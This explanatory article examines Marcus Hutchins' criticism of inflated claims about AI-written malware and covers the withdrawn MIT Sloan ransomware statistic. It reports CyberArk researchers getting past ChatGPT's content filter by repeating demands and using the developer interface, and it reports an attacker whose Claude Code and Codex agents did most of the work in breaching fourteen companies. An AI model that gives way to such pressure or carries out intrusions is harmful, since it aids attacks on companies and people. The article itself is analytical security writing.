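# Marcus Hutchins' criticism of exaggerated claims about AI-generated malware

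## Who is Marcus Hutchins, and what did he say about ChatGPT and malware in 2023?

Marcus Hutchins is a British malware researcher who publishes under the name MalwareTech. Malware is software written to harm a computer or to steal from, spy on or extort its user. Hutchins became famous in May 2017, when he stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading form of ransomware (malware that encrypts or steals data so that criminals can demand payment). OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks security companies were warning that criminals would use it to write malware. Hutchins has disputed such warnings since early 2023. He accepts that criminals use AI, but thinks much of what security companies and the press say about the results is exaggerated or false.

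### Career

Hutchins started the MalwareTech blog anonymously in 2013, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, to explain how malware works. By about 2016 he had a job in threat intelligence, which he described to the podcaster Jack Rhysider as taking botnet malware apart and finding ways to see whom it had infected. (A botnet is a network of infected computers under a criminal's control.)

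WannaCry hit on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact a web address whose domain name nobody owned, and it quit if the connection succeeded. Hutchins (2017), in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, recounts that he routinely registered the domain to count infections, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. Once he had registered it, new copies of WannaCry connected to the address and shut themselves down. He learned what he had done only afterwards, and confirmed it by blocking the connection on a test machine and watching the ransomware run. Luck played a part, since, as Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out, some researcher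 was bound to register that domain and Hutchins got there first.

FBI agents arrested him that August over earlier work. In April 2019 he pleaded guilty to two of ten counts. Prosecutors said he had helped create and sell Kronos, which stole banking logins, and a related program between July 2012 and September 2015 (Krebs, 2019). Hutchins told the court he had made bad decisions as a teenager, though he was 21 by the end of that period. The judge sentenced him to a year of supervised release and no prison time. MIT Technology Review's *A light sentence for a famous hacker* reports that WannaCry strongly influenced the decision.

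So he has experience both creating malware and defending against it. He is now Principal Threat Researcher at Expel, a security company that monitors customers' systems for intrusions. Expel announced in October 2025 that he would work on malware analysis and threat hunting. He published his first essay on ChatGPT more than two years before he took that job.

### The cookie stealer

Hutchins set out to answer the claim that ChatGPT would let people with little skill write advanced malware. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made a moderate version of this claim in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (January 2023). He conceded that the chatbot's code was not very good, but thought that it gave unskilled hackers abilities they had lacked and that the technology would improve. Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023), an industry report from the same month, rated abuse by cybercriminals a more immediate threat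 than abuse by states.

Hutchins replied in February 2023 with a test, described in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*. He asked ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies from the Chrome browser. Cookies are small records that websites leave in a browser. Some of them keep the user logged in, so a thief who copies them can often get into an account without the password. ChatGPT returned a short C program that looked plausible but could not have worked.

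The program looked for the cookies in one fixed folder, with a placeholder for the user's name. The real location depends on the Windows version, the Chrome version and the drive, and on Hutchins' own computer the file was in a different folder. The program also read the file in the wrong format, since Chrome stores cookies in an SQLite3 database. It couldn't decrypt the cookies, which Chrome has encrypted since version 80. It also only displayed what it found on the victim's machine, so someone would still have had to write the code to send the data to the attacker.

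Hutchins spotted all this because he reads code, knows how Chrome and Windows store data and has built malware himself. A person without that background would not have known why the program failed. He thought asking again was little help, because ChatGPT gave a different program each time, which made it miserable to debug several pieces and fit them together. The chatbot also accepted too little text at once to handle anything larger than a snippet.

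Hutchins thinks people overrate chatbots that write code because they equate programming with typing code. He says most of the work is figuring out what the program has to do, choosing a way to do it and knowing the limits of that choice. He compares AI to earlier steps away from machine code, noting that a Python programmer doesn't need to write C but is still a programmer. The hacker described in headlines would therefore have to understand malware design in depth without being able to code, and also be unable to search the web for the ready-made malware that was already available.

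The essay prints only one output from the test. Hutchins doesn't say how many attempts he made, or whether he tried pasting the failure back into the chat and asking for a correction, which is the most obvious thing for a beginner to do. His conclusion about beginners rests mostly on his own experience of having to steer the model. His argument about repair also applies only when the code is broken. If a model gets the folder, the format and the decryption right the first time, the beginner's ignorance matters much less. Hutchins was judging the ChatGPT of early 2023 in this part of the essay, and his description of what chatbots can code is long out of date. By April 2026 he was saying on a podcast from his employer, published by Finch (2026) in *AI malware*, that an expert could hand the duller coding tasks to AI and finish a little sooner. His point about knowing what to build has held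 up better, though a strong model can do some of that too.

### CyberArk and polymorphic malware

The other main claim the essay criticized was a technical one from the security company CyberArk, and this criticism depends much less on how well ChatGPT could code.

Early antivirus programs used signature detection, which recognised malware by fixed patterns in its code. Hutchins shows the weakness of this method with simple arithmetic. A program that needs the number 2 can store a 2 directly, store a 1 and add 1, start from zero and add 1 twice, or store a 3 and subtract 1. The result is the same, but the instructions in the file differ, so a scanner that looks for one version will miss the others. Polymorphic malware exploits this by rewriting its own code, so that no two copies look alike and the antivirus company would need an endless supply of signatures.

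In January 2023, Eran Shimony of CyberArk and a co-author argued in *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* that ChatGPT made polymorphic malware easy to create. On the website, they got past the chatbot's content filter by insisting and repeating their demand. When they sent requests through OpenAI's interface for developers, no filter seemed to apply, possibly because their code called text-davinci-003, a related model, rather than ChatGPT. They then asked for the same function again with different system calls, and received a variant that did the same job in a different way.

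Shimony and the co-author's novel idea was to do the rewriting on the victim's computer. Their proposed program would arrive with only a Python interpreter and no harmful code, so nothing on the disk would look malicious. It would then ask ChatGPT for each harmful component as text, check that the component worked, run it and perhaps delete it afterwards.

They wrote in their summary that this malware could "easily evade security products" with very little effort by the attacker. The body of the article is more careful, referring to products that rely on signatures. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Researchers Demonstrate ChatGPT's Ability to Generate Evasive Polymorphic Malware* (2023), repeated the broader claim, with a machine-written summary saying that the malware escapes "most anti-malware tools". As for the effort required, ITPro's *Security experts develop method of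 generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reported that CyberArk's experts had needed weeks to build their proof of concept.

Hutchins called the claims misleading or false and raised five objections. One was that ChatGPT struggled to write working code, and that even the example in CyberArk's article did not run. Shimony and the co-author had half expected this. In their design, the malware encrypts a test file with the code it has received and sends the file to the attacker's server. If the server cannot decrypt the file, the malware requests new code from ChatGPT. This deals with faulty code but adds steps, and Hutchins' next objection was that the scheme was convoluted, could break in several places and would work only until OpenAI noticed and blocked it.

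His most important objection is that security products had long since stopped depending on signatures alone. They use behavioural detection, which recognises malware by what it does on a machine, whatever its code looks like. They also run suspicious programs in emulators (imitation computers) and sandboxes (sealed-off ones) to see what happens. Ransomware, for example, has to open the victim's files and replace them with encrypted ones, whether its author or ChatGPT wrote the code and however it is written. In the 2026 podcast, he said that malware could rewrite itself a billion times a second with very little effect on a product that monitors which files it opens and which other programs it interferes with.

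Behavioural detection is not necessarily hard to beat. Hutchins' blog has several articles on bypassing endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that watches individual computers for malicious behaviour and can isolate them. But those techniques target the monitoring itself, and rewording the malware's code does not have the same effect. The objection to the claim in CyberArk's summary therefore seems right, but it is weaker against the narrower claim about signatures, which is close to true by definition.

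The objection about Python is that Windows can't run Python programs without extra software, so a criminal would normally use a tool to convert the code into an ordinary Windows program. The tool wraps the code in its own loader, so the changes to the code inside gain the attacker nothing. Encrypting the code with a new key for each copy would hide it better and needs no AI.

Last, criminals could already buy something better. Crypting services are paid criminal services that disguise malware so that security products miss it, and according to Hutchins they get past most modern antivirus techniques as well as signatures. He thought CyberArk had forced ChatGPT into a process that ran better without it. By contrast, the abstract of a conference talk that April, HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), listed the high cost of developing polymorphic malware as one of its main difficulties and said that ChatGPT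 removed it. That cost falls on someone who writes such a system from scratch, whereas Hutchins had in mind the ordinary criminal, who can rent a crypting service instead.

He also complained that CyberArk's malware was not polymorphic, because an outside service did the rewriting. This objection is mostly about terminology, since a program that fetches newly written code every time it runs still changes in the way that matters for signature scanning.

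Of Hutchins' objections, only the complaint about faulty code concerned ChatGPT's ability, and it is out of date because that model has been superseded. The risk of being blocked comes from relying on someone else's service, so an attacker with a private model would avoid it. His points about behavioural detection, packaged Python and crypting services would hold even if ChatGPT wrote flawless code.

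In the essay's one forecast on this subject, Hutchins agreed that ChatGPT would get better, but expected its filters to improve too and put it out of reach of the unskilled people it was supposed to help. This forecast depended on how AI companies would behave, and CyberArk's experience with the developers' interface was already a reason to doubt it.

### Phishing, forum posts and troll farms

Hutchins was just as skeptical that ChatGPT would transform phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. In response to the claim that criminals with poor English could now write perfect emails, he said they already had Google Translate and could hire a fluent speaker for a small fee, as they had done for decades. He also doubted that ChatGPT would let beginners write convincing messages. When he asked for one, it wrote a stock warning about a compromised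 account, and he thought most readers could have done better. An attacker gets a more persuasive result by copying a genuine company email, including its layout, and changing the words.

Hutchins' low opinion of ChatGPT's translations dates from early 2023. He admits that translation software often gets grammar, tone and formality wrong, which a better model would correct. Criminals can still copy a real email without AI. Neither point has much bearing on the volume of phishing, however, and in the 2026 podcast he granted that automatic writing could be expected to produce larger campaigns.

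People who disagreed with Hutchins often sent him links to hacking forums where users discussed malware made with ChatGPT. He regarded these posts as circular evidence. If he announced that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans, he argued, people would start looking for it, and he could then cite their conversations as proof that the money existed. Hackers were likewise talking about ChatGPT because the security industry had spent months advertising it as a hacking tool. The posts he had seen came from people selling access to the chatbot, competent programmers showing off, and beginners asking why their code did not work.

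This is a good reason to dismiss posts that only make claims, but a weaker reason to dismiss posts that include a script. Schneier had quoted an example from the security company Check Point, in which a forum user shared a Python program with several encryption functions and said the chatbot had helped finish it. Hutchins' categories allow for such users if they could already code, but he does not say how many posts he looked at, and readers cannot check how many fell into each category. His warning about circular evidence applies regardless of the model, while his categories describe a few months of forum posts.

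Hutchins did expect some criminals to benefit. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text on request, so he looked for operations that consist mainly of conversation. Troll farms, which pay people to post and argue online under false identities, often employ hundreds of staff, as do scam gangs that pose as technical support. A model could write some of the replies if it stayed cheaper than workers in developing countries. In October 2026, Hutchins used the same idea against trolls. Tech Times' *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026) describes his bot, which runs on a local AI model and argues with suspected serial harassers for as long as they keep replying.

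## Does AI let unskilled people write dangerous malware?

Hutchins thinks that it mostly does not, and his main reason has little to do with how well AI writes code. He doesn't believe that a shortage of code is what holds criminals back. Put together from his 2023 essay and the April 2026 interview that Finch published, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Criminals who cannot write malware can already download it for free or buy it.
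2. They have the malware ready before an attack begins, so whether someone spent three months or three hours writing it makes little difference to the victim.
3. Criminals did not need AI to reach large numbers of victims. They were building botnets of up to millions of machines without it.
4. An attack also takes a way to deliver the malware, servers to control it and people to run the operation.
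5. So faster code removes only a small part of the work and changes little for the victim.

The fourth premise comes from Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence analyst at Expel who took part in the same interview.

The second premise is right about a single attack but weaker over a longer period. Security companies eventually learn to recognise a given piece of malware, and a criminal who can replace it in three hours loses less than one who needs three months. The third premise shows that skilled criminals could already attack on a huge scale, but not how many more people would try if it took less skill. Walton's premise seems the most important to me-too arguments about code, but it is reassuring only as long as AI helps with nothing else.

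### Tests at three skill levels

Hutchins also tested AI himself by using it to write malware, once with all his experience and once while pretending to know nothing about coding or malware. In the interview, he described results for three levels of skill. As a pretend novice, he usually got code that did not work. Someone who could code a bit and knew a little about malware got programs that relied on very common techniques, which antivirus software was likely to catch. As an expert, he saved some time but got no new techniques or ways to evade detection.

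He attributes the middle result to LLMs tending to give common answers. A model learns from a huge amount of text to predict what is likely to come next, so the more often people have written about a way of stealing passwords, the more likely the model is to suggest it. Security companies also know the popular methods and build their detection around them, so the model's most likely answer tends to be one that security products already catch. An expert can tell the model which methods to avoid, but a middling user does not know which ones those are.

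This plausibly describes what a model does by default, but a model can do more, since AI companies also train models to produce code that works, and a user can ask for a rarer answer. The tests are hard to assess because Hutchins did not name the models in the interview or say how many programs he asked for. He has also worked with malware for more than 15 years, so he can only guess how a beginner would behave.

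The research organisation RAND had people attempt a set of hacking exercises, with up to eight hours and help from the chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder exercises. This fits what Hutchins found for novices. But in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no real knowledge of security.

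An agent can run its own code, see what went wrong and try again, while a chatbot's user has to do much of this themselves. A beginner's inability to repair code therefore matters much less with an agent, and Hutchins' result for novices was already out of date for agents in the month he described it. But the RAND exercises had no active defenders, so they don't test his other claim, that security products would catch malware produced by a moderately skilled user.

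### WormGPT and the risk ratings

When Hutchins says that criminals would need specialised models for serious hacking, people often bring up WormGPT, a chatbot marketed for cybercrime. He says it is a poor open-source model with instructions to behave like a hacker, and compares using it to painting a house with a toothbrush. In his view, criminals lack the money, computing power and researchers to build a good hacking model, while states have all three and have probably built such models already. He expects criminals to get such a model only if an AI company releases one.

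Hutchins may well be right about WormGPT, but criminals don't have to build anything. They can use ordinary commercial models, or wait for free ones to catch up. Epoch AI (October 2026) estimates that lag at about six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

At the end of the interview, the host asked both guests to rate the threat from AI malware from one (business as usual) to ten (the end of the world). Hutchins gave current models a three and anything released in the next two years perhaps a five. Walton said six. Neither explained what their scores would mean in practice, so the scores mainly show that two colleagues who agree on most of the facts differ on how worried to be.

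### AI in real malware

Eight days after the interview, Hutchins published a case that made him take back part of his theory. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group he calls HexagonalRodent, which Expel believes with high confidence works for the North Korean state. Its members pose as recruiters and approach software developers who work on cryptocurrency projects. They send each applicant a coding test containing hidden malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

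Hutchins recognised AI's involvement partly from the emojis. The small program that loads the group's malware had at one point contained long, formal comments explaining every step, and many emojis. Programmers rarely use emojis in code because they are slow to type on a desktop computer, but some AI tools use them constantly. He did not consider this proof. The evidence was better for two tools still in development, because the group had accidentally leaked some of the prompts behind them. OpenAI told Expel that the group had made only limited use of ChatGPT and gained no novel capabilities from it.

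The campaign worked. A misconfigured server exposed one of the group's databases, which listed 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected systems. The wallets added in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million, though Hutchins could not establish how much of it the group stole.

He concluded that the case partly refuted his theory that AI was unlikely to make malware much easier to develop. HexagonalRodent attacks individuals, and most personal computers have only the security software they came with, if any, so it hardly matters whether the code is easy to detect. He was more surprised that leading EDR products raised no immediate alert when a few victims opened the coding test at work. Alerts came only after the vendors had added rules for the addresses of the group's servers.

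Hutchins attributes this to luck. The group wrote its malware in NodeJS and Python, which are unusual choices for malware but normal on a developer's computer, so the malware blended in with the victim's ordinary work. This is a problem for his confidence in behavioural detection, which depends on malicious behaviour looking different from normal activity. It is less clear that AI was responsible. The group's main programs, BeaverTail and OtterCookie, had been around for some time, and Hutchins could not tell whether AI had helped to write them originally. His best evidence of AI authorship concerns the two unfinished tools.

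AI did help the group with the work surrounding the malware, building websites for fake companies and making portraits of their fake executives. Walton had counted such work among the natural barriers to cybercrime. AI also caused the group trouble, because several targets asked a model to check the coding test and it easily found the malware.

The malware that Google described in November 2025 uses AI differently, by calling a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reported that Google had found at least five malware families that used AI to change themselves and hide from defenders.

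The five differ more than that suggests. PromptFlux was at an early stage and could not do any real damage, according to ThreatCluster, and Google cut off its access to the Gemini model. Hutchins had predicted in 2023 that malware relying on ChatGPT would lose its access in the same way. FruitShell gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but the prompts inside it are fixed text meant to fool AI security tools. QuietVault steals developers' login tokens. Flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, by a critic of Hutchins, notes that PromptLock was a university project.

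PromptSteal is the most serious of the five. Google Cloud says APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it in June 2025 to search for and steal data. PromptSteal takes some of its commands from a model and is in real use, so Hutchins' critics are right that such malware exists. But this does not show that the model made the attack harder to stop. By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting "productivity gains" in malware development, which is close to Hutchins' description.

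Google's later *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google has caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

### The amateur who breached fourteen companies

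APT28 and HexagonalRodent are both state-backed, so they are poor evidence about amateurs. A case from June 2026 is much better evidence, and the hardest for Hutchins to explain. The owner of a hacked server found that the intruder had been using it to attack other targets, copied the intruder's files and gave them to the malware researchers at OALABS. The files included logs of more than 1,000 sessions with two commercial AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

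OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude and Codex did most of the technical work. The researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), conclude that the attacker did not need to be an expert, because the agent supplied much of the skill he seemed to lack. Claude raised nine policy violations across the logged sessions, and Codex raised one. The models were already at least a generation old.

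This is very different from a novice being stuck with code that does not run. It also weakens the argument that code is only a small part of the job, because the agents handled several other parts too.

The attacker still made mistakes. He asked Claude to help with his CV, which included his full name, and he left logs of his crimes on someone else's server. The logs contain no evidence that he made money. Walton's point about people and infrastructure holds to that extent, since breaking into a company doesn't guarantee a profit, but the companies were still breached. The case also has little bearing on whether an amateur can write malware that gets past a good EDR product.

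This case is harder to dismiss because there are others. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that several individuals had run multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Walton himself had mentioned in April that someone had used Claude to hack Mexican government bodies, mostly through known flaws that those bodies could have patched. He thought the main benefit of AI was that it let one person do the work of a team.

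Expel's write-up of the interview describes the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can carry out attacks, but the best attackers have gained no fundamentally new powers. This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because a lower floor is what Schneier was worried about in January 2023.

### Will language models "cap out"?

Hutchins bases his expectations for the next few years on his general view of LLMs. He said in the interview that LLMs can only simulate reasoning, that this "caps out at a certain level", and that they would probably reach their limit before they could replace a human operator. He had given his reasons in an August 2025 essay, *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*.

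Hutchins based his view that AI models cannot reason partly on a puzzle in which a traveller has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong two together. Early models could solve it, but failed when someone replaced the wolf with a lion, which would not trouble a person who understood the answer. Later models handled the lion but failed on other versions, such as one in which everything fitted in the boat at once. Developers fixed those failures too. Hutchins suspected that they had added special components for particular problems, but he offered no evidence of this, and the suspicion makes his theory hard to test because he could attribute any success to a patch.

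Hutchins also argued that someone who had read everything ever published should be making breakthroughs constantly, yet LLMs had made none. He thought that more data and larger models no longer produced noticeable improvements, and he expected publishers to put more of the human writing that models learn from behind paywalls. He acknowledged that a breakthrough could change things and said he was open to being proven wrong.

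Hutchins was wrong about AI's ceiling. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

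Hutchins could reply that AI companies had eight months to prepare for that kind of test, but that reply does not work for discoveries, which have no existing answer to copy. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI's AI settled a question about the speed of matrix multiplication that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Many of them had expected a different answer.

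Whether any of this is "true" reasoning depends on the definition, and it matters little to the victim of an attack. Hutchins' claim about human operators has held up better. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). None of these results measures how well AI-written malware avoids detection, so his argument about common techniques remains largely untested on the newest models.

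The gap between Astra's two scores lends some support to another of his points, that LLMs work best inside systems built by skilled people. But only the people who build those systems need the skill, not those who use them. The attacker in the OALABS case had copied Claude Code from a software developer whose server had been hacked, so he did not even have to install it himself.

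## What was wrong with the MIT Sloan and Safe Security ransomware paper?

The OALABS logs show which attacks involved AI and what the AI did. Such evidence is rare, so it is hard to know how much cybercrime depends on AI. In April 2025, four researchers nevertheless estimated that 80.83% of ransomware attacks did. They counted every attack by eight ransomware groups as dependent on AI, though there was very little evidence that most of those groups used it. They then divided that count by the number of attacks by just ten groups.

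In the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, circulated before journal review, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Threat actors are people or groups that carry out cyberattacks. Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is affiliated with it. The other two authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for the cybersecurity company Safe Security, which Baxi had co-founded.

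The authors failed to distinguish attacks by groups that use AI from attacks that AI carries out. Their subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and their summary described AI as automating entire attacks with little human help.

### How the authors got 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues don't show their calculation, but two of their tables are enough to reconstruct it. One lists eight "AI-enabled" groups and their attacks, and the other lists ten "AI-associated" groups, with separate figures for 2023 and 2024. The table below combines the two and totals the columns.

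| Group | Events in 2023 | Events in 2024 | Source cited for the "AI-enabled" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | US government advisory, June 2023 |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | US government advisory, August 2024 |
| Play | 344 | 340 | None (not among the eight) |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | None (not among the eight) |
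| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | US government advisory, May 2024 |
| ALPHV | 346 | 155 | US government advisory, December 2023 |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Security company's article on detecting Cactus |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Web page on an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Security company's report on FunkSec and AI |
| **The eight "AI-enabled" groups** | **2,262** | **2,272** | |
| **All ten groups** | **2,751** | **2,811** | |

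The eight groups had 2,272 events in 2024, which is 80.83% of the 2,811 ransomware events the paper gives as the recorded total. But 2,811 is exactly the sum of the ten groups' events for that year. The only attacks in the total that don't count as AI-enabled are the 539 by Play and Medusa.

The figure is therefore eight groups' share of ten groups' attacks. A real total would include every other ransomware gang, such as Clop, which the paper calls AI-powered but leaves out of both tables.

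The two tables also contradict each other. If Play and Medusa belong among the "AI-associated" groups, the same method gives 100%. Under a chart, the paper gives a third version, in which the top ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. This cannot be true if the total consists of those ten groups' attacks.

Smaller errors suggest that nobody checked the numbers carefully. The paper assigns the 2,811 events to 2024 in one place and to 2023 and 2024 together in another, although its own figures show 5,562 events for the ten groups over the two years. It also swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta between the tables, which doesn't affect the sum.

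The authors wrote of a "dramatic surge" in ransomware and in AI-driven attacks, but their figures don't show one. The eight groups had ten more events in 2024 than in 2023, and their share of the ten groups' attacks fell from 82.2% to 80.8%. Some of the 2023 events are also doubtful, because the table has 117 for RansomHub, which first appeared in February 2024, and 34 for FunkSec, which first appeared towards the end of that year. Without those events, the eight groups' attacks rose by about 8%, but their share still fell slightly.

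### The evidence that these groups used AI

Even with a proper total, this method could not measure how many attacks involved AI, because the researchers counted every attack by a group they had labelled AI-enabled. If one LockBit member had used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks would have counted as AI-enabled. LockBit also rents its ransomware to other criminals, so one attacker's use of AI is little evidence that the others used it.

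The sources for the labels are weak. Four are general advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, about particular groups. The one on LockBit dates from June 2023, so it cannot show what the group used in 2024. For Akira, the authors cite a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction, and the year they were measuring was 2024. The source for DragonForce is about an attack on one company, EvoEvents.

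FunkSec is the only one of the eight groups for which the paper cites a report whose title presents AI as something the group already uses. That report is by the security company Check Point. Counting only FunkSec gives 74 events out of 2,811, or 2.6%. This is not a good estimate of AI use either, since it keeps the faulty total and other groups may have used AI without anyone noticing. But it shows how heavily the 80.83% figure depends on the labels given to the other seven groups.

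Siegel and colleagues never explain what qualified a group for the label. They come closest in the introduction to a longer list of 29 threat actors, but the sentence describing those actors breaks off after "for whom resources represent".

The paper also treats ordinary criminal behaviour as a sign of AI. It says that LockBit 3.0, a version of the LockBit group's ransomware, uses AI models to choose when to start encrypting, often at night, at weekends or on holidays. A person could choose those times without AI. Its example of AI setting ransom demands is REvil, which charged victims according to what they could afford, but criminals can estimate that by looking up a company's revenue. It also cites Clop's ransomware for skipping system files, which requires only a short list of files to ignore. These groups may have used AI, but none of this is evidence that they did.

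The paper makes a similar leap with phishing. It claims that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022, and cites a press release from the security company SlashNext. The press release's title gives a 1,265% increase since the launch of ChatGPT, but that figure covers all phishing emails, including those that people wrote themselves.

### WannaCry and other old malware

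The paper's strangest claim is that WannaCry, the ransomware that Hutchins stopped in 2017, and NotPetya, a destructive program from the same year, were examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". WannaCry did spread by itself, but by following fixed instructions for finding and infecting computers with a particular flaw in Windows. Siegel and colleagues seem to have confused this kind of automation with AI.

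The paper also describes Emotet and Ryuk as ransomware families with "AI-like features". Emotet is not ransomware but a program that installs other malware, as the paper explains in its next sentence. The paper lists Maze and Conti as examples of AI-powered ransomware too, although Maze shut down in 2020 and Conti in 2022, before the period the paper covers.

Other examples were demonstrations by security researchers, including EyeSpy and BlackMamba, a program that used AI to rewrite its own code. The paper acknowledges that some of what it describes happened only in "controlled environments", but still concludes that such capabilities are "de facto the standard" for ransomware.

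The 80.83% figure was not based on any of these old programs and demonstrations. They are better evidence of how well the authors knew the subject than of whether the figure is right.

### Criticism and withdrawal

The figure spread for months. In May 2025, Siegel's co-director Stuart Madnick told members of Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to *AI and Cybersecurity*, the group's summary of its annual conference. Baxi also spoke at the conference, on a panel that Siegel moderated. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that criminals no longer relied on "manual orchestration". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* predicted that this share would shrink.

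That autumn, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized the paper in a thread on Mastodon, calling it "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. He objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence. He said the claim was also untrue, since he monitored many of the groups himself, and he cited Emotet as an example of malware that had been gone for years. He later called this kind of work "cyberslop", his word for baseless claims about AI threats by trusted institutions that profit from them. MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

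Hutchins joined the criticism on LinkedIn after the paper was withdrawn, so his post cannot have caused the withdrawal. He credited Beaumont's criticism and noted that the link had still worked a day earlier. He helped to discredit the paper by explaining the flaws in its method to a wider audience. He wrote that the authors counted an attack as using AI if the group behind it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that they never explained how they knew this about any group. Both points are correct. He did not mention the faulty total, which is at least as serious and takes only addition to find.

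Hutchins also wrote that he had tracked many of the groups professionally and could testify that they did not use AI. His expert testimony is useful, but he claims more than he can support. In the April 2026 podcast, which Finch published, he said that it is often very hard to tell whether AI wrote a piece of malware, because turning the code into a finished program removes much of its original structure. Someone who tracks a gang may see no sign of AI, but cannot see what its members type into a chatbot. The same goes for Beaumont. Still, it was up to the authors to show that the groups used AI, and they had not done so.

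Siegel said that he and his colleagues were working as fast as possible on a new version. According to TechRadar, he said the paper's main points were that ransomware attackers are using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can already prepare. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper, whose authors had promised "hard data" and given a figure as precise as 80.83%. His second point also suggests that this figure was not a measurement of AI use, since researchers still needed to find a way to measure it.

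MIT Sloan had also promoted the research in an article on its website. According to an editor's note in the current version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the school removed references to the working paper. The article still includes the advice on AI defences and the warning that attackers regularly use AI. That warning is reasonable and does not depend on the statistic.

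Critics also suspected a conflict of interest. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page listed two authors as Safe Security employees but did not mention the funding or the board seats. The paper also recommended using AI to quantify cyber risk and cited an article on Safe Security's website about how the company was transforming that field. Safe Security stood to gain from an alarming figure, but this doesn't prove that it influenced the one in the paper. Siegel did not address these ties in the statement TechRadar quoted.

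The promised revision does not seem to have appeared by mid-2026. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), covering the quarter of the withdrawal, mentions neither the paper nor its removal, and *Newsletter #63* (2026), covering the second quarter of 2026, lists no new version. *Newsletter #62* (2026) announces a €700,000 grant, shared with two partners, for a related project that will use large collections of malware to help distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones. The researchers will face the difficulty Hutchins described, since a finished program often contains few clues to who or what wrote it.

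### Was it fraud?

By April 2026, Hutchins was describing the paper more harshly. In the podcast that Finch published, he called it "outright fraud" and said that its authors had backed up fraudulent claims with fraudulent data. He did not prove this, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and his examples were evidence only of error. The authors published the tables that show how they got the figure, which suggests carelessness more than concealment, though it doesn't rule out deception.

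Hutchins also said that not a single claim in the paper was factual, which is an exaggeration. Siegel and colleagues were right that criminals use AI for phishing and voice cloning. Their list of 29 threat actors includes APT28, the Russian group that Google later caught using PromptSteal. Many of the paper's distinctive claims were wrong, but it also contained a fair amount of ordinary material about AI and crime.

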